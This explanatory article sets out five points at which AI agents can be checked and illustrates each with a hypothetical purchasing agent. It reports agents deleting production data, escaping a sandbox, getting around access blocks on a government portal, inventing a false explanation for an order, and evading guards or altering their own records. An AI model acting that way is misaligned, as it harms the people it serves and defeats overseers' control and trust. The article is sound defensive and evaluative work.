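# When to check an AI agent: at design, before deployment, at runtime, after an incident, and continuously

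## AI agents and the five points at which they can be checked

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that can change things outside it. It is usually built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. Instead of stopping after it returns text, as a chatbot does, an agent might send an email, run a command or place an order, then take in the result and go on to its next step.

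The people who build and use AI agents need to know whether an agent behaves as it should. They can check an agent at five points: during design, in trials before release, while it acts, after something has gone wrong, and repeatedly over months of operation. They have different evidence at each point, and by the later ones some harm may already have happened.

### Why actions differ from answers

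A single tool call by an agent is an action, and the whole sequence of its steps on one task is a trajectory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a prompt injection on a chatbot and on an agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email. The chatbot may produce misleading text, while the agent may run unauthorised code or send private data to a stranger. A reader can ignore misleading text, but a payment that an agent has sent can be recovered only if someone at the receiving end agrees to return it.

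Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends a good deal on the system it acts on. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds, and the backups sat on the same storage volume as the data (Jacobs, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). The loss looked permanent for some days, but the cloud provider then recovered the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). The makers of a television series may have been less lucky. An agent with access to their production server reportedly erased the finished season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

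Purchases go wrong too. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, a Swedish article that draws on CBS News, has the story of an agent that booked a speaking slot at Davos for $30,000, which its user could not afford. (The story comes from the founder of an automation company, speaking about a customer, so it is an anecdote.)

The running example is a hypothetical purchasing agent that searches suppliers, compares quotes and places orders for a company. It takes 10,000 actions a day, or about one every nine seconds. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) works through a similar agent and sets requirements for it, which are statements about its behaviour that a check should confirm or refute. For example, only approved vendors may receive orders, and a human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros (Koch's illustrative figure).

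The agent could also split one purchase of 8,000 euros into two orders of 4,000 with the same supplier. Each order would pass, but the trajectory would defeat the purpose of the rule. Koch notes more generally that an agent can look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable whole. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of 262 papers that people should validate agents over trajectories in context and not only part by part.

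People rarely see a trajectory itself. They see a trace, the recorded version, which may be incomplete or false. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose agent put four cartons of 18 eggs into a grocery cart, though he had not asked for eggs. He checked out, evidently without noticing them, and the eggs arrived. The order was on record, but when he asked for an explanation, the agent found no note of why it had chosen four cartons. It then said it had misread a line on his shopping list, which was wrong because the list had no line for eggs.

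### The five modes

A mode is one of the five points at which people check an AI agent's behaviour. Each mode is defined by what evidence exists at that point and what people can still prevent.

| Mode | Evidence that exists | What people can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time | Architecture, code, permissions, instructions and list of tools; no behaviour yet | Any harm, since the agent has not run |
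| Pre-deployment | Trajectories from trial runs | Any harm outside the test environment |
| Runtime | The action at hand and the steps that led to it | That action, if the agent has to wait for a verdict; otherwise only later ones |
| Forensic | Traces and other remains of a known or suspected event | Further spread and a repeat, but not the event |
| Continuous | A series of test results and live records over weeks or months | The rest of a decline, once someone notices it |

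The entry for pre-deployment testing holds only if the test environment is closed. *"Rogue" AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a reported case in which an agent under test got out of its sandbox (a walled-off computing environment), continued unauthorised activity for several days and gained access to accounts on several services. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a trial in which somebody forgot to replace the real supplier's address with a dummy, so the supplier received the test orders as real ones.

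In a runtime check, the guard is the program, model or person that carries out the check. An inline check makes the agent wait for the guard before its prompt or action goes ahead, while an asynchronous check lets the agent carry on as the guard works. Prempti, an experimental tool described by the CNCF (a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software), is a simple inline guard. It intercepts a coding agent's tool calls before they run, compares each one with written rules, and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

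Such a guard can catch only problems that show up in the information it receives. Prempti receives each call as the agent declares it, so if the agent compiles a program and runs it, the log records those two commands but not what the program did to the machine. Some guards also use signals from inside the model, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that these signals and the record of the agent's actions require different access and carry different risks of misreading.

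A guard's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Suppose 20 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 actions in a day are harmful. A guard that misses 2 of the 20 has a false-negative rate of 10 percent. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is about 1 percent. The two rates are shares of different totals, so they should not be added or averaged.

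### Pairs that people confuse

Design-time checking and pre-deployment testing both happen before launch, but they reach conclusions in different ways. Someone checking the purchasing agent's design can reach a conclusion without running the agent. They read its permissions and find that its credentials work only for approved suppliers. If the installed credentials match the documents, the agent cannot order from anyone else, whatever the model inside it produces.

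A tester runs the agent, perhaps on 500 invented requests, and counts the orders that go wrong. Zero out of 500 is encouraging, but it is only a sample. Mirto and colleagues point out that the same starting point can lead to different trajectories on different runs. One correct run therefore doesn't show that the agent will always handle even that request correctly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes simulation, which gives statistical coverage, from model checking, an exhaustive search through the possible states of a formal model, which gives a proof within some bound. The proof covers only what someone has managed to write into the model. People will mostly learn by watching the agent whether it orders a sensible number of printer cartridges.

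Runtime checking evaluates one action at a time, while continuous checking examines the system over time. The word "continuous" can obscure this difference, because a guard that examines every one of the 10,000 actions, every day of the year, is still doing only runtime checking. Suppose the purchasing agent gradually comes to favour a supplier whose prices run 2 percent above the best quote. Every order is within budget, so the guard passes them all. An analyst doing continuous checking would find the pattern by comparing this month's orders with those from the spring.

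*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) defines continuous assurance as a recurring process of checks that run on a schedule or after a change to the model, its sources, its permissions or its tools. The checks are meant to catch operational failures before users rely on degraded output, not to prove that an open-ended agent is correct.

Forensic work and auditing can involve the same people reading the same logs, but forensic work starts from a known or suspected event. For example, a pallet of the wrong goods arrives, and an investigator works backwards from it. An audit can start from a requirement or a scheduled date. An auditor might draw 200 of last quarter's orders above 5,000 euros and look for the approval for each, with no reason to think anything is wrong.

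An auditor can use evidence from any of the five modes, so auditing does not need its own. An audit of permissions before launch is a design-time check, and a quarterly audit of live orders is a slow form of continuous checking. It may be too slow. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that document-based audits at single points in time cannot keep pace with agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. If the auditor finds an order without an approval, forensic work begins at that point.

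Investigators and auditors depend on records that someone decided earlier to keep. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore includes logging trajectories in its pre-launch checklist and advises companies to keep the logs for at least as long as the rollout lasts.

### Borderline cases

In shadow running, the agent receives live requests but its actions are not carried out. The purchasing agent reads real requests and drafts orders, while a human buyer places the actual ones. Qi and colleagues list this under runtime assurance. By the two defining facts, it belongs to pre-deployment testing, because the evidence is a set of trial trajectories and all harm is still preventable. However, if the agent asks real suppliers for quotes, it is already acting on the world. Also, no supplier answers a suppressed order, so the rest of that trajectory depends on a guess about what the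 supplier would have done.

Qi and colleagues put limited rollout under the same heading, with better reason. The company gives the agent 2 percent of its work, about 200 actions a day, and the orders are real. A guard may check each action, which is runtime checking. The decision to go from 2 percent to 20 depends on how the agent has performed over several weeks, and it can prevent only the harm that the wider release would cause. That decision fits continuous checking best, although a release manager might reasonably call it the last test.

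A guard that only logs is harder to classify, and the literature is inconsistent. Koch defines a runtime guardrail as something that intervenes during execution, yet includes "log-only" among the decisions a control can make. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) separates tools that observe and report from those that observe and intervene, and notes that the surveyed papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". Prempti can do either. In monitor mode, it evaluates every call against the same rules and records the result, but blocks nothing.

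A guard that only logs its verdicts is still a runtime check, because it judges each action as it happens, but it prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the log. A recorder that stores calls without judging them is not a check, though forensic work may later depend on its records.

An asynchronous monitor that can stop the agent some minutes later is also a runtime check, but it can prevent less. If the purchasing agent acts about every nine seconds, it will take about 35 more actions before a monitor that needs five minutes can halt it. The monitor can then prevent only the actions that remain, if there are any.

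OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents falls on the boundary between runtime and after-incident checks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. By then it is too late to prevent anything in the session. The automated review is a very late asynchronous check, and the human review of flagged sessions is forensic work.

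### Other divisions in the literature

Writers in 2026 have divided these checks in several other ways. Dantas and colleagues use three moments of verification: before execution, when the whole plan is available; at runtime, when the checker has the next action or the next few; and after execution, when the trace is complete. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, they place 15 before execution, 8 at runtime and 6 after execution, while 9 have no defined moment.

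Dantas and colleagues classify checks by when they occur relative to a single task. If a program approves each of the purchasing agent's plans before the first step, they would call this pre-execution verification, even if the agent has been in service for a year. In the five-part division, it is an inline runtime check. They also classify AgentBench and Agent-SafetyBench, two collections of test tasks for agents, as post hoc, presumably because scoring happens after the run. That describes the run fairly, but for someone deciding whether to release an agent, it matters more that the run involved no real customers.

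Qi and colleagues use four tiers: upfront, training-time, runtime and post hoc. The upfront tier combines methods that reason from an agent's structure (hazard analysis and static checks) with methods that observe trial runs (simulation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the agent). The training-time tier has no counterpart among the five modes because training changes an agent rather than checking it.

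Koch places design-time, runtime and assurance layers beneath a layer of governance objectives to decide where a control belongs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts requirements in a similar way. Koch's scheme has no separate layer for tests before release. Its assurance layer covers incident review, audits and monitoring for drift, which is change in an agent's behaviour or surroundings after its approval.

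The five-part division makes two distinctions that these schemes omit or blur. Before release, it separates reviewing the agent's design from testing the agent, and someone with results from only one of these knows much less than a heading like "upfront assurance" suggests. After release, it separates investigating a single incident from tracking a trend. An investigator with one bad order and its trace can learn a lot about that order but very little about whether the agent is getting worse.

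Research on trends also looks sparse. Mirto and colleagues classify 105 of their 262 papers as mainly about behavioural evaluation and 14 as mainly about temporal validity, which covers changes in behaviour after release. The gap is wide, though a single reviewer screened the papers and the counts don't measure their quality.

The additional categories overlap somewhat. The same log of the purchasing agent's orders can be used by the guard that blocks an order, the investigator who traces a bad delivery and the analyst who compares orders from month to month, so the type of check depends on how the log is used.

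## Latency, coverage and evidential value

The guard, the investigator and the analyst read different amounts of that log at different times, and can draw different conclusions from it. Their checks differ in latency (how long a check takes), coverage (how much it examines) and evidential value (how much its result should change anyone's mind). Latency and coverage each include several quantities, and a check can do well on one and badly on another.

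### Three kinds of latency

Added delay is the time an agent spends waiting for a check. Detection delay runs from a harmful action to the moment someone or something notices it. Response time runs from detection until someone acts on it.

If an inline guard took three seconds per action, the purchasing agent, working around the clock, would complete about 7,400 actions a day instead of 10,000. But the company would have no detection delay for anything the guard recognises, because the guard checks each action before it happens. An asynchronous monitor doesn't slow the agent, but it detects problems after a delay. Design reviews and pre-deployment tests delay the launch without slowing the agent's work, so two weeks of testing adds the same delay whether the agent goes on to take ten actions or ten million.

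A reviewer's response time can also delay the agent. If the guard holds every order above 5,000 euros for a manager to review and the manager is at lunch, the agent waits an hour for a decision that takes a minute.

In a case in Australia, both detection and response were slow. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending in an internal evaluation got around blocks on the Medicare statistics portal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI discovered this during a review in August and emailed the agency on 10 September. Detection therefore took between six and eleven weeks, and the warning took at least ten more days. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public inbox that staff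 checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to alert the national cyber security centre. A faster monitor would have led to earlier discovery, but it would not have shortened OpenAI's investigation or made staff check the inbox more often.

Even a short detection delay can be too long. *StepSafe* (2026) scores monitors separately on detection and prevention. A monitor gets credit for detection if it intervenes at any step of a harmful trajectory, but it gets credit for prevention only if it intervenes at or before the step where the harm occurs. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger at step 4 and the monitor objects at step 6. The monitor gets credit for detection but not for prevention. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that review after the fact cannot satisfy a regulation that demands prevention.

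### Coverage of events, circumstances and requirements

Event coverage is the share of the agent's actions that a check reaches. An inline guard can reach every call that passes through it, but an agent that can run code could bypass it with a program that calls a tool directly, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes.

Cost also leads companies to check only some of an agent's actions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends heavier monitoring for high-stakes agents and points to computer networks, where operators may log one packet in 1,000. At that rate, a reviewer would see 10 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 daily actions. If 20 of those 10,000 are harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful one about every 50 days.

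A company can instead run a light check on every output and a thorough check only on suspicious ones. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of its classifiers, which screen model outputs for policy violations, from 23 percent to about 1 percent. Event coverage stays complete, but anything the light check misses never reaches the thorough one.

A guard can examine every action for a year and still see only the circumstances that arose that year. If no supplier went bankrupt between order and delivery, even a full log won't show the company what its agent would do in that case. A tester can simulate that bankruptcy on the first morning of testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that formal methods can in principle examine all cases within some context. A proof that the agent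 can order only from approved vendors therefore holds for every quote and every bankruptcy.

That proof covers one requirement, and the company may have thirty. Coverage of requirements is the share of them that a check can confirm or refute. A guard can enforce the spending limit but will have difficulty enforcing "order sensible quantities". Koch treats a requirement as a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if, among other things, the event is observable beforehand and the rule is definite enough to decide. *Beyond Task Success* likewise argues that not every important requirement belongs at runtime. Runtime monitoring is particularly weak on requirements about whole trajectories. Dantas and colleagues found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. An investigator can judge almost any requirement, including one that nobody thought to write down, but only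 in the cases that are discovered.

Gaps in coverage also affect what a missing record means. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes separate labels for an expected event that working sensors did not record ("unobserved") and one that they might have missed ("unknown"). Suppose the log contains no approval for an order of 7,000 euros. If the approval system was recording normally, the approval is unobserved, and if it was down for an hour that morning, the approval is unknown. Even "unobserved" does not prove that nobody approved the order, because a manager may have done so by phone. (Brömme's scheme is conceptual and comes without any tests of how well it works.)

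### Evidential value as a likelihood ratio

Evidential value is how much a check's result should change a reasonable person's belief in a claim about the agent. A likelihood ratio puts a number on it. This is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief, written as odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

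Suppose a company is 90 percent confident that its purchasing agent is sound, meaning that the agent breaks the company's requirements no more often than the company can accept. A sound agent passes a certain test 99 percent of the time, and an unsound one passes it 60 percent of the time. If the agent passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, so the odds that it is sound rise from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1. The company should then be about 94 percent confident, which is a small gain from a test that sounds demanding.

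This test gives strong evidence when an agent fails but only weak evidence when it passes. In a group of 1,000 agents, 900 of them sound, 891 of the sound agents and 60 of the unsound ones would pass. About 6 percent of the agents that pass would therefore be unsound, so a pass should raise the company's confidence that an agent is sound only from 90 percent to about 94. Of the 49 agents that fail, 40 would be unsound, so a failure should cut that confidence from 90 percent to about 18.

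More tests help if their results are independent. Passing five such tests would raise the company's confidence that the agent is sound to about 99.1 percent. Passing a single test that unsound agents pass only 5 percent of the time would raise it to 99.4 percent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests with harmful prompts. Suppose one model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and a better one does so once in 2,000. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 1.3 times as likely from the better model as from the worse one (Kaur gives the inverse, 0.77). Someone who was 50 percent confident that the tested model was the better one should then be about 56 percent confident. If both harm rates are ten times higher, the same clean result is nearly 14 times as likely from the better model, so a test that is good evidence about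 common harms can be poor evidence about rare ones.

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as a clean run of roughly 4,400 prompts at the lower pair of harm rates. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did at the 10 percent rate.

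The pass rate of unsound agents is the hard number to obtain. The company could plant a known fault in several copies of its agent, for example by having them ignore pack sizes, and count how many pass. Kaur calls such faulty copies positive controls and says that laboratories routinely build them but almost never report the resulting rate. Without that rate, both the 60 percent and the 94 percent in the example are guesses.

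A decision to launch usually depends on several claims, and confidence that they all hold is usually lower than confidence in each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part had seven components that all had to hold, and reaching 95 percent confidence overall required about 99.3 percent in each. Seven independent claims at 94 percent each would give only about 65 percent overall. The paper also reports that credible numbers were hard to produce, so the likelihood ratio is probably more useful for comparing checks than for calculating exact confidence.

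### What lowers the value of a result

Unrepresentative conditions usually make it easier for an unsound agent to pass. Suppose the testers' invented requests are all tidy and unambiguous, so that 95 percent of unsound agents pass instead of 60 percent. A pass would then raise the company's confidence in the agent only from 90 percent to 90.4 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a statistically valid test needs cases drawn at random from real operating conditions, an accurate copy of the environment and a correct way to decide what counts as a pass.

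Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, prompts within these sets had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and only 0.057 to the real queries. This shows the attack prompts do not resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

Near-duplicate prompts also weaken the evidence from a test. If testers write prompts in families of 25 variations and the answers within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case a pass is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

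A checker that shares the agent's faults also gives false comfort. If two guards each miss 10 percent of harmful orders independently, together they miss 1 percent. If they always miss the same orders, the second guard adds nothing and the company still misses 10 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as capability rises. Neither result gives a miss rate for guards on purchase orders, but both are a reason to be wary of using one copy of a model to approve the actions of another.

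A clean record may be almost no evidence that an agent followed the rules if the agent can alter it. The agent could leave a clean record whether or not it broke a rule, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Brömme distinguishes an agent's report on itself from a record made by a gateway or a receipt from an outside system. A cryptographic seal is evidence that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but the record may already have been false or incomplete.

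An inline guard can also produce better records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes guards that sign and timestamp a record of each action they allow or block, including the rule they applied and the outcome. These records identify what carried out an action more reliably than who originally delegated the task.

### One bad order in all five modes

The purchasing agent has to buy 40 toner cartridges, which the supplier sells in boxes of ten at 120 euros a box. The agent mistakes this for the price of one cartridge and orders 40 boxes, or 400 cartridges, for 4,800 euros. The supplier is on the approved list and the total is below the 5,000-euro limit.

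At design time, a reviewer could have noticed that the order form has no field for pack size and that the agent can spend almost 5,000 euros without asking anyone. Changing either could have prevented the order. The reviewer could not have known that the agent would misread this price. A proof that only approved vendors receive orders would have been correct but would not have prevented this order.

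**Pre-deployment.** Suppose the agent makes this kind of mistake on one order in 200. A tester who ran 500 realistic requests would have had a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and the company could then have fixed it before launch. If the tester had written all the supplier pages and priced every item individually, the chance would have been zero.

**Runtime.** A guard that applies the company's written rules would have let the order through, because the order breaks none of them. A guard that compared the quantity with last year's consumption could have held it. A language model used as a guard might well have repeated the agent's mistake if it read the same supplier page. An asynchronous monitor that raised the alarm after five minutes could still have saved the money if the supplier accepted cancellations for an hour and somebody in purchasing read the alarm in time.

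**Forensic.** The pallet arrives on Thursday, so the detection delay is two days. An investigator can find the misread price if the trace includes the supplier's page as the agent saw it. The company can then try to return the toner and search its open orders for the same mistake. But the investigator cannot tell from this one case how often the mistake happens.

In **continuous** checking, an analyst reviewing a month's spending would probably not notice a single 4,800-euro toner order, but might notice that the agent has ordered ten times too much on thirty occasions since April. Most of those orders were for pens and staples, and nobody in the stockroom complained. The discovery would come too late to stop the toner order, but it could help the company trace the errors to a model update in April and prevent more of them.

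### The modes compared

The entries below describe typical checks, and a careful test can easily be worth more than a careless design review.

| Mode | Latency | Coverage | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-time | Delays the launch; can find faults before any harm | No events; all circumstances in the model; few requirements | High for what the design rules out, if the installed system matches it; low for the agent's judgement |
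| Pre-deployment | Delays the launch; can find faults before real-world harm | Trial events; circumstances the testers chose; requirements they can score | Depends on how often an unsound agent would pass; usually low for rare harms |
| Runtime | Inline: added delay, but a verdict before the action. Asynchronous: no added delay, but some detection delay | Up to every event that passes the guard; only circumstances that arise; requirements the guard can decide from one action and its history | Can be high for the action at hand; limited for the agent in general |
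| Forensic | No added delay; detection delay from hours to months; response time depends on people | One event and those connected with it; the circumstances of that case; almost any requirement | High for the cause, if the records are complete and the agent could not alter them; low for how often it happens |
| Continuous | Usually no added delay; a trend may take weeks or months to show | Many events, or a sample; circumstances that arise over time or in repeated tests; requirements about totals and trends | Grows with the length of the record; older results count for less after the agent or its surroundings change |

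## Checking the design before the agent runs

A review of the purchasing agent's design can establish which actions it can take and in what sequence, as well as which suppliers it can order from. If none of its listed tools cancels contracts, the agent can't cancel one directly. If it has a payment tool but no bank credentials, the bank will refuse its payment requests. And if the developers have limited its workflow to a fixed set of steps, a program can list every sequence in which the agent could take them.

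Faults in design seem common enough to be worth looking for. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, cite an analysis of 1,642 recorded agent runs that attributed 44.2 percent of the problems to poor system design. (That figure includes badly written prompts, which a check of structure would not find.)

### Can the agent place an order without approval?

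Many agent frameworks represent a workflow as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow to each step that may follow it. The graph below covers purchases above 5,000 euros, all of which need a manager's approval.

| Step | Who or what acts | Steps that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Read request |
| Read request | Language model | Compare quotes; reuse last order |
| Compare quotes | Tool | Approval |
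| Reuse last order | Tool | Place order |
| Approval | Manager | Place order; end, if the manager refuses |
| Place order | Tool | End |

A developer added "reuse last order" so that the agent would not collect new quotes for something it bought last month. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a program that can test whether this opened a way around the manager. It removes the human steps from the graph and searches what is left:

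1. Delete "approval" and every arrow into or out of it.
2. From "start", the agent can reach "read request".
3. From "read request", it can reach "compare quotes" and "reuse last order".
4. "Compare quotes" now leads nowhere, because its only arrow went to "approval". "Reuse last order" leads to "place order".

The search has reached "place order" without going through a manager, so the graph fails the check. The program returns the path as a counterexample: start → read request → reuse last order → place order.

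The developer repairs the graph by making the arrow from "reuse last order" point to "approval". A second search, again with "approval" deleted, finds no arrows out of either middle step and ends after four steps without reaching "place order". This proves that every path to "place order" in this graph goes through "approval", because any path that avoided it would remain after the deletion, and the search follows every remaining arrow.

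Agentproof's basic check for human approval only looks for a human step somewhere in the graph, so the broken graph, which has one, passes. The search above is an optional, stricter version. Both are fast. Xavier and colleagues measured about 105 milliseconds for their structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes, and the workflows they wrote for their evaluation had only 5 to 12 nodes.

A later change can still break the repaired graph. Suppose the developer adds a step after "place order" that lets the agent find a replacement supplier and order again if the first runs out of stock. The search would pass this graph because every path to "place order" still goes through "approval" once, even though nobody has approved the second supplier.

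The company therefore also needs a rule that an approval must come between any two orders. To check this rule, Agentproof searches combinations of a step and a status, where the status records whether an order has gone out since the last approval. The graph fails if the agent can reach "place order" when an order has already gone out since the last approval.

This second rule is not enough by itself, because an agent that orders first and asks afterwards would satisfy it. One example policy in *Agentproof*, meant to require approval for software deployments, contains only this kind of rule. Under the paper's definition, a workflow with a single deployment and no approval would pass.

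The search also treats every arrow as one the agent might follow. If small and large purchases shared the same "place order" step, the search would report the permitted path for a 300-euro order as a violation, because it ignores amounts. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms so that the search misses no path in the graph, but they have not measured how often they occur.

### What tools and platforms verify

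Flandre and colleagues sort design-time checks into three categories. Schema checks test whether the output of one step fits the input of the next. Behavioural checks cover constraints on what an agent should do, such as a safety policy. Multi-agent checks test for message-routing faults, such as an agent that no message can reach or two agents waiting for each other.

Their survey of ten industrial platforms found schema checks on six, behavioural checks on two and multi-agent checks on two. No platform offered all three, and four offered none: Anthropic's Claude SDK, Google's Vertex AI ADK, DSPy and AutoGen. Both behavioural checks are test suites, which belong to pre-deployment testing because they run the workflow. Nine of the ten had their own runtime checks.

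A company can add a separate checker to a platform that lacks one. Agentproof reads workflows from four frameworks, including AutoGen and Google's ADK.

Flandre and colleagues built a checker with twelve rules. One requires a strong action, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires a message to identify the same person or thing as the action it triggers. The purchasing agent would break that rule if a manager's approval of one order released a different one.

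They tested the checker on 48 workflows for moderating social media and Wikipedia, half of them with planted errors, and on 168 variants that arranged the same logic differently. It found every violation. The planted errors broke the same twelve rules that the checker applies, so the perfect score shows only that it applies those rules correctly. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how many faults in real workflows the rules would catch.

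The evidence for Agentproof has a similar weakness, because the researchers created its 18 test workflows themselves and included typical mistakes on purpose. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step, but these counts don't estimate how common such problems are in workflows in use. Agentproof also found a missing human review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed, which is a smaller but more persuasive result. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for this kind of checking their lowest certainty rating because it rests on this one study.

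### Permissions and sandboxes

If a company gives the purchasing agent no credentials for the payroll system, it doesn't need a guard to check each of the agent's 10,000 daily actions for attempts to read the payroll. Nobody has to check for that again unless the permissions change. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. PocketOS would have kept its database if its coding agent's credentials had not allowed deletion.

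Telling an agent to choose less powerful tools is a poor substitute for limiting its tools in the design. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they commonly picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked. They did so more often after the weaker tool had failed temporarily. In that situation, prompt instructions helped only a little, while additional training helped considerably more. Labels showing each tool's privilege level might also help, and some tool protocols already allow them, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports finding no earlier evaluation of whether agents use them.

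The company could give the purchasing agent two ordering tools. The purchasing system itself would reject any order above 5,000 euros made with the first tool. The second tool would have no limit, but the agent could use it only after "approval". This also removes the false alarm about small orders, because the reachability search can treat only the second tool as sensitive.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing an agent as giving each component a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no credentials unless someone has explicitly granted them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts agents like OpenAI's Codex, which run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with Claude Code, whose strictest permission mode requires the user's approval for every tool call. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of source code, found five coding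 agents that rely mainly on containers, a common type of sandbox, and others that ask the user about individual tools.

Someone has to choose a sandbox's boundary carefully, but only once, whereas a user who approves tool calls may have to make the same decision forty times in an afternoon.

Sandboxes add overhead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that for one design, IsolateGPT, the overhead was less than 30 percent on most of the queries in its tests. *SideKernel* (2026) says that most users of coding agents run no sandbox, though it calls this observation anecdotal.

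A sandbox works only if every relevant effect has to pass through it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, which isolates tools the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through a separate tool server. By contrast, ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, filters network requests instead of clicks, because any change to a website's data must eventually reach the site as a request.

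### Skills verified in advance

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as reordering stationery. A sandbox can restrict what the scripts do, but the instructions go into the model's context. The review *SoK* (2026) notes that the only boundary there is the model's adherence to its own instructions, which prompt injection can bypass.

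In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that without verification, a person must approve every irreversible call made under a skill, and that busy people then approve everything without reading it. He proposes verifying skills before the session starts instead. Each skill comes with a signed list of what it may do, such as making payments or calling a named tool, and with one of four verification levels.

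| Level | What happened beforehand | When a person must approve an irreversible call |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every time |
| Declared | An authorised signer examined the skill and vouched for its list | Only for calls outside the list |
| Tested | The skill also passed trials with agents inclined to destructive actions | Only for calls outside the list |
| Formal | A program checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | Only for calls outside the list |

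Suppose someone has verified the stationery skill for orders from two suppliers. The agent can then order from either without waiting for a person, but it still needs approval to pay a third company. The agent cannot raise the skill's level during the session. If someone approves a change to the skill, the skill must be verified again before the next session. Metere describes the formal level as aspirational.

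A skill reaches the "tested" level if every change to a set of test files matches an action that the log records as approved and executed, and every such action matches a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every planted mismatch and raised no false alarms. But the simulation approved every request automatically, so a skill that deleted all the files could still reach this level as long as the log recorded each deletion.

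Metere also points out that the comparison doesn't check content. If the agent ordered 400 toner cartridges instead of 40, the order would still go to the right supplier and match its log entry.

### Where the guarantee stops

A proof about a workflow graph applies to the agent only if the graph matches the software. In one framework, Agentproof recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names. It would treat a step called "manager sign-off" as a language-model step and raise a false alarm. A step called "humanise email" would cause a worse error, because Agentproof would presumably delete it as a human step and miss any unapproved path that ran through it. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, and the proof does not cover the changed version. Continuous checking is needed to confirm that the checked version is still in service.

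Many agents have no fixed workflow to check. If the language model chooses each next step, the graph has one central node with arrows to every tool and back. The search will correctly find that the agent can reach "place order" without approval, but the developers already know this. Dantas and colleagues conclude that static checks work only for finite workflows specified in advance, and that realistic deployments mostly generate their plans while running.

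An agent can write out its whole plan before it takes the first step. Flandre and colleagues describe a proposal by Meijer in which a program then checks that plan, for example to confirm that no confidential document can flow into an outgoing email. In *LACUNA* (2026), a compiler checks each model-generated action before the action runs. Both are inline runtime checks, though they use design-time checking methods.

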